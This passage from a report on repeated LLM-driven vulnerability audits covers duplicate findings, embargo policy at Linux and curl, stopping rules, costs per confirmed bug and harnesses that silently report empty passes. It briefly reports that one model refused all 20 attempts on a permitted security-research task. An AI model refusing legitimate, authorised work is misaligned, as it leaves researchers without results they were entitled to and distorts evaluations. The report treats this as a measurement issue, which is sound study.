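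People who use the same models have the same blind spots, as repeated passes do, so estimates of how many findings remain come out too low. Sprague (2026) makes this point in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, but is HackerOne's chief executive and so has a commercial interest in human researchers.

Events at curl in August 2026 suggest how large the blind spots can be. Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Within days, the security company AISLE sent 29 reports, which led to six published vulnerabilities, according to the company's own account, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). The original posts were public, however. If two people had run Mythos and Codex Security that week, their agreement would have suggested that nothing remained.

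Reporters also choose the same popular targets. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects more multi-party disclosures because AI-assisted finders are auditing the same foundational code. A high duplicate rate may therefore mainly reflect a project's popularity. The same applies within a project, where many reporters may search the network code and ignore an old driver. Finding no duplicates in the driver could mean that it has many undiscovered bugs, or only that nobody else has looked.

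These biases push in different directions, and a count of duplicates doesn't show which is larger. An auditor can learn more from the overlap between their own passes, where at least the code and setup stay the same.

### Whether to keep model-found bugs secret

If other people will find the same bug within days, an embargo may protect nobody. In the kernel mailing-list thread *explain what is and is not a security bug* (2026), Linux creator Linus Torvalds proposed treating any security bug found by AI as public. He argued that a bug found with more or less standard tools is by definition not secret. Kroah-Hartman agreed, citing weeks of duplicate reports, but wanted to keep full reproducers (the code that triggers a bug) out of public view.

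The kernel documentation now says that reporters must treat AI-found bugs as public, but should say only that a reproducer exists and send it privately if asked. For bugs that are still secret, the kernel team will normally hold back a finished fix for at most seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Dropping the embargo therefore saves little time once a fix is ready, and matters more because the bug may be public before anyone has written a fix.

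In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, argues that maintainers used to owe researchers a quick response because researchers supplied scarce insight and kept it confidential. Valsorda says that maintainers and attackers can now both run the models, and the hard part is working out which results are real. Valsorda concedes that not everyone has the best models yet, but expects open ones to catch up within one to three months.

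Joshua Peisach objected in the kernel thread that such bugs are public only in theory, because someone still has to look for them. He argued that an announcement draws the attention of people who would never have looked. His example was Dirty Frag, a kernel flaw that its finders publicised on a dedicated website before there was a patch.

Bagnall saw a different reason to coordinate. Models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time, at least against opportunistic attackers with little skill. How much this helps depends on the software, since a desktop program may update itself overnight, while some engineers at Bagnall's company seem to spend all their time planning upgrades of one cloud platform.

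Since 26 October 2026, curl has had reporters file low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as public issues, and only high and critical ones stay private. Over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. Stenberg accepts that public filing gives attackers slightly more time, but it also lets more people help assess the reports and look for related mistakes before a release.

Both sides are partly guessing about what attackers know, because a duplicate shows only that a second person found and reported the bug, and attackers don't report the bugs they find. At Samba, about two-thirds of the valid bugs had a single reporter, and publishing one of those early could tell attackers about a bug they didn't know about.

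How often a bug appears in an auditor's own passes gives some indication of how likely outsiders are to have found it. In Paina and colleagues' benchmark, other models usually found the bugs that one model had found in every run, so a flaw that every pass reports is a poor candidate for a long embargo. A bug found in only one pass is a safer candidate only if few people are looking. If a bug has a 5% chance of turning up in any one pass, and each outsider runs one pass, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 10% with two outsiders and 92% with 50.

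## Deciding when to stop

Different stopping rules can end the same audit at very different points. In Wu and colleagues' ten passes over Pillow, every pass reported at least one location that no other pass did, so a rule to stop after a pass with nothing new would not have ended the audit within those ten passes, whatever their order. A limit of $20 per new location would have ended it after about six passes. A fixed plan of three passes would have reported about three-quarters of the locations that all ten did.

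| Stop when | Works if | Fails because |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of passes is complete | New findings fall off as they did in earlier audits | The code may be larger or harder |
| *k* passes in a row add nothing | Any remaining bug would turn up often | Rare bugs stay hidden, and a crashed pass looks empty |
| The next pass should add too little | Passes are alike and matching is accurate | Many rare bugs can add up to a small forecast |
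| A confirmed finding costs too much | The auditor knows the cost of checking and the share that prove real | That share may fall in later passes |
| The audit meets a reliability target | Known bugs resemble the unknown ones | The setup may never be able to reach the target |

One advantage of fixing the number of passes in advance is that nobody can stop early because a pass found little. Running more than one pass is easy to justify, since Simecek and colleagues found in HoF-Bench that a single pass recovered on average 68% of the vulnerabilities that four passes found. Any particular number is harder to justify. Anthropic's guidance on securing source code, reposted in traeai's *使用大语言模型保障源代码安全*, recommends several runs on a new codebase and warns against expecting the last one to find nothing, because further runs can keep finding vulnerabilities in a large codebase even when nobody changes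 it.

### What an empty pass proves

Suppose each pass has a 10% chance of finding a particular bug, independently of the other passes. The probability that five passes all miss it is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor needs 29 passes.

| Chance per pass | Chance that five passes all miss the bug | Passes for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
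| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

Failing to find a particular bug in five passes is good evidence that it is absent only if such a bug would turn up in at least 45% of passes.

Waiting for several empty passes in a row before stopping helps less than one might expect. In the earlier example of 50 hard bugs, where each pass has a 1% chance of finding any given bug, about 61% of passes find none of them. Once only those bugs are left, an auditor who stops after two empty passes in a row will run four or five passes on average and find about two of the 50. Waiting for three in a row roughly doubles both the number of passes and the number of bugs found.

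*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) reports the defect counts from an audit that stopped after one clean round. Claude agents checked about 7,000 lines of written instructions, not program code, for a multi-agent system. The nine rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. Stopping at the first round that found two or fewer would have missed 14 of the 51 defects. Calboreanu recommends waiting for two clean rounds in a row when repeating the study. Calboreanu also fixed defects and widened the checks between rounds, so some of the late defects may have been new or previously out of scope.

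The auditor can also stop when the expected number of new findings per pass falls below a threshold, which doesn't require waiting for a streak. To forecast that number, the auditor divides the number of singletons by the number of passes. But the 50 rare bugs would together add only half a finding per pass, so a threshold of one would end the search with nearly all of them undiscovered. The forecast also gives critical and trivial flaws equal weight, so it may make sense to calculate it separately for severe findings.

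### When the chance itself is uncertain

The figure of 29 passes depends on knowing that each pass has a 10% chance of finding this bug. An auditor is likely to know, at best, the average chance for similar bugs, some of which will be much harder to find than others.

The beta-binomial model allows for this. It treats each bug's chance as a draw from a range around the average, and a number called κ (kappa) sets how wide the range is, with smaller values meaning more variation. For an average chance *p*, let *α* = *pκ* and *β* = (1 − *p*)*κ*. The probability that *k* passes all miss the bug is then

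*β*/(*α* + *β*) × (*β* + 1)/(*α* + *β* + 1) × … × (*β* + *k* − 1)/(*α* + *β* + *k* − 1).

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) uses this formula to predict what retries gain on coding problems. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* estimates κ at about 6.8 for vulnerability detection. With that value and an average detection probability of 10% per pass, the formula gives a 0.66 probability that five passes miss the bug, instead of 0.59. The difference is larger after 29 passes, when the probability is still 0.30 instead of 0.05. Reaching 0.05 takes about 480 passes, but that figure is only a rough guide because it extrapolates far beyond the ten runs per model used to estimate κ.

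This kind of extra variation also occurs outside security. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found it in a mathematics test and a test of AI agents, and concluded that standard methods substantially underestimate uncertainty. The variation was more extreme on the coding problems, where each of the 16 models tended to solve a given problem either nearly every time or almost never, so retrying would rarely change the result.

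### What the next finding costs

A pass over Pillow cost Wu and colleagues about $161 in model fees. The second pass added 32 locations on average, at $5 per location. The third added 18 at $9 each, and the tenth added 5.5 at $29 each.

These are prices for unconfirmed locations. To get the cost of a real finding, add the cost of checking one location and divide by the share that prove real:

(cost of pass / new locations + cost of one check) / share real.

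The table gives the result for three combinations of checking cost and the share of findings that are real. The calculation is this report's own, because Wu and colleagues didn't check the Pillow locations.

| Pass | Search cost per new location | $2 check, 30% real | $100 check, 30% real | $100 check, 2.5% real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | $5 | $23 | $350 | $4,200 |
| 3rd | $9 | $36 | $363 | $4,360 |
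| 10th | $29 | $104 | $431 | $5,170 |

The $2 price for a check is roughly the cost of reviewing and testing each candidate in Mjolnir, and the $100 price is for an hour of an engineer's time. The 30% is the share of tested findings that produced evidence at runtime across Wu and colleagues' 14 other projects. That share ranged from none of 34 in OpenAI's Python library to 41 of 46 in a business software kit. In ImageMagick, which handles images as Pillow does, it was four of 162, or 2.5%. Some findings without such evidence may still be real, so the true costs could be lower.

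With a cheap automated check, the tenth pass costs over four times as much per real finding as the second because it turns up fewer new findings. With an engineer doing the checking, it costs only 23% more. An auditor who thought the second pass was worth paying for would then have little reason to skip the tenth, unless late findings are more often false. If the share of new findings that are real fell from 30% in the second pass to 10% in the tenth, the cost per real finding would rise from $350 to about $1,290. Nobody has published a comparison of early and late shares for Pillow, so an auditor should measure the share among recent new findings rather than use the average for the whole audit.

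Checking also uses much of the models' own time. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) examined 300 sessions in which a small Qwen model searched open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Testing a suspicion took 11.1 times as long as forming one, and testing took 73.8% of the total time. In HoF-Bench, repeated reviews of the findings accounted for most of the model fees.

An audit can run out of reviewers' time before it runs out of money. At Teleport, Picard's team tried a multi-stage harness that produced so much noise that human triage quickly became the bottleneck. Wu and colleagues still had 808 untested findings, 704 of them in the operating system FreeBSD. With a backlog that large, another pass mostly adds to it, and it would be better to spend the money on checking findings.

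### Average costs and other models

The average cost of a finding so far is a poor guide to the cost of the next one. Ten passes over Pillow found 243 locations for $1,610, or less than $7 each, but the tenth pass cost $29 per new location.

Most published costs are averages, which don't show what further runs would find. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) takes "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48 and gets an upper limit of $417 to $833 per reported finding, before any human checking. Anthropic also says the run that found its best-known OpenBSD bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

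The cost rule can also compare another identical pass with a change of model. After one gpt-5-mini pass over Pillow, the published overlaps and prices imply the following:

| Second pass | Cost | New locations | Cost per new location |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini again | $161 | 32 | $5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $71 | about 35 | $2 |
| GPT-5.5 | $900 | about 28 | $32 |

After ten gpt-5-mini passes, GPT-5.5 would add at most four locations, each costing $225 or more. A stronger model could be worth much more in a harness that doesn't give every model the same list of places to judge.

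### Spending limits

An audit needs a spending limit even if the auditor has a better criterion for stopping. *Agentic Security* (2026), which covers tools for simulated attacks, describes a scan that normally finished within an hour but once ran for six because a tool kept investigating a single parameter.

Cloudflare sets a separate budget for each repository because costs vary too much between repositories to set one for a whole run. Each repository has a strict cap on tasks, which between 50 and 200 workers carry out. Budgeting by repository lets the company spend more on those that are producing findings. Within a repository, it fills coverage gaps until nothing new appears, and each additional pass costs about half as much as the initial search. If a pass finds a quarter as many bugs as the initial search, it therefore costs about twice as much per bug.

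Under this approach, a repository with a few rare but serious flaws looks much like a clean one and will lose funding early. Keeping a small part of the budget for repositories with few findings would reduce that risk.

A limit can also cut off a search that was about to succeed. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) gave agents more than its usual 20 minutes and $5 on ten tasks involving business-logic flaws. They succeeded in eight attempts, three of which exceeded both usual limits. Seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved, so the extra budget had a limited effect. In the Qwen sessions, agents abandoned 63% of the tests they started, and some of the suspicions behind those tests may have been right. Reaching a limit is a reason to stop spending, but it is weak evidence about what remains in the code.

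### Reliability targets

A reliability target specifies how many known vulnerabilities an audit must find and with what probability. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* set a target of finding at least 45 of 50 publicly known vulnerabilities with a probability of at least 80%. An average of 45 would not be enough, because many audits would find fewer. If every vulnerability were equally easy to find, each would need about a 92% chance of being found at least once.

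Simecek, Čadek and Buran of AISLE presented the study at a 2026 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Running the strongest model repeatedly to reach the target cost $41, while a mix of cheap models reached it for under $1.

The strongest model found an average of 26.7 of the 50 per pass. If it had found each one equally often, four passes would have met the target. It presumably needed many more because it found some of them only rarely, and a different model may find those more easily. Mixing models raises the chance of finding the ones most likely to be missed, and that chance determines how long it takes to get from 40 to 45.

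The choice of vulnerabilities probably makes the difference look larger than it would be in an ordinary audit. The selection kept only vulnerabilities that models detect inconsistently. This excluded the easy ones, which any model finds in one pass, so repetition and variety could help more. It also excluded the ones that no model ever found, which would have made the target harder to reach in every case.

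HoF-Bench, from the same company, didn't filter its vulnerabilities this way. Twelve passes divided among three inexpensive models found 70 of the 95 for $66, while four passes with GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 for $128. The mix of models still found more for less money, but it cost about half as much as the single model, compared with less than a fortieth in the earlier comparison. All 80 passes with ten models together found only 85 vulnerabilities, one short of the 86 needed for a 90% target.

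An auditor can test a stopping target on an old version of the code with known flaws, then run the same number of passes on the current version. The result depends on how closely the old flaws resemble the ones that remain. Cloudflare calls any recall figure speculative and instead checks whether repeated runs still add bugs or coverage.

### Passes that only look empty

All of these rules can fail if a broken pass counts as a clean one. Cloudflare's harness logged some provider errors as successful runs with no findings, and the company advises checking the content of each response as well as whether the request succeeded. When a search finishes suspiciously fast and creates no follow-up tasks, something it depended on has usually crashed. This is one reason Cloudflare repeats any search that finds nothing.

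Other harnesses have had similar problems. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examined 12 open-source harnesses, two of which Evron helps maintain. A report with no findings could mean that the code was clean, that the model had missed the flaw, or that the harness had dropped the code or the finding. The reports usually looked the same in all these cases.

Three of the harnesses treated a model's reply as "no vulnerability" if they couldn't parse it. One accepted a finding only if the reply began with the word "TRUE". If a provider's update changed how the model began its replies, every file could look clean.

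Stored results are a particular danger for repeated passes. One harness, raptor, saved the model's verdicts and reused them whenever it received an identical request, with no expiry date. A second pass over unchanged code could therefore return the first pass's answers and appear to confirm that nothing was left to find. Another harness, VulnHunter, has an option that skips any repository with an existing results file. When Evron tried it on such a repository, it scanned nothing. Maintainers have since fixed many of the problems Evron reported, including those in raptor, but an auditor should still turn off the reuse of stored results before a new pass.

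A model may also refuse to do the work. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, GPT-6 Astra refused all 20 of its scheduled attempts. The study counted these as blocked and left the model unranked. Counting them as failures would have given Astra the same score as a model that had tried all 20 and found nothing. *Agentic Security* likewise gives a separate verdict to attempts that end in an error or a refusal, and does the same when the budget runs out before a review.

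A pass that finds nothing new should still report most of the bugs found earlier, so the auditor can use them to check that the pass worked. On Pillow, 56 locations appeared in all ten passes and every pass listed at least 125, so a pass that returned none of the 56 would almost certainly be broken. For a first pass, the auditor can instead include a test file with an obvious flaw. Neither check will catch a pass in which only a tenth of the tasks failed, so the auditor also needs to count how many tasks finished, failed or were refused.

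Leaving a failed pass in the incidence table also distorts the forecast. In the three-pass example, adding a fourth pass that crashed without reporting anything lowers the forecast from 1.7 new findings to 1.25.

### A short procedure

1. Before starting, decide what evidence confirms a finding, the most a confirmed finding may cost and the total budget.
2. Run four passes with the same setup, with stored results turned off and no access to earlier reports.
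3. Rerun any failed or refused tasks before adding a pass to the incidence table.
4. Merge the reports, then check the findings. If there are too many, check random samples of singletons and recurring findings separately.
5. Forecast the new findings in the next pass and multiply by the share of singletons that proved real. Divide the cost of the pass and its checks by the result.
6. If the cost is within the limit, run another pass and repeat steps 3 to 5. If it isn't, try one pass with a different model or a changed harness, and continue with that setup only if its new findings are worth the price.
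7. When neither option is worth the price, or the budget runs out, stop. Record the code version, the setups, the unfinished tasks, the unchecked findings and the last forecast.

Suppose each pass in the three-pass example costs $161, checking a finding costs $100, and four of the five singletons are real. A fourth pass should add about 1.7 findings, about 1.3 of them real. The pass and its checks would cost about $328, or $246 per confirmed finding. That is below a limit of $500, so the auditor would run the fourth pass.

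The limit on what a company pays for another finding should depend on the harm a missed flaw could do. The company might reasonably set a much higher limit for code that checks passwords than for an internal reporting tool.

### When to audit again

Stopping applies to one version of the code and the setups that the auditor tried. Several events can justify a new audit:

- **The code changes.** For a small change, auditing only the edited files can miss a deleted file that contained a security check, or an untouched file that the change has made unsafe. Evron recommends running full scans as well. Cloudflare uses them as periodic sweeps, since one can take hours (the longest took just over 14), and suggests smaller harnesses for individual changes.
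- **A better model comes out.** One or two passes will show whether it finds enough to justify more.
- **The harness changes.** New rules or a repaired parser may reach code that earlier passes never examined. The auditor should clear any stored results first.
- **Someone else reports a flaw that the audit missed.** Tracing where the harness lost it will show whether to repeat the search or change the setup, and the same gap may have hidden others.
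- **The program's use changes.** If an internal tool goes on the public internet, findings that the auditor rejected because no attacker could reach them may become exploitable. Rechecking those is cheaper than a new search and should come first.
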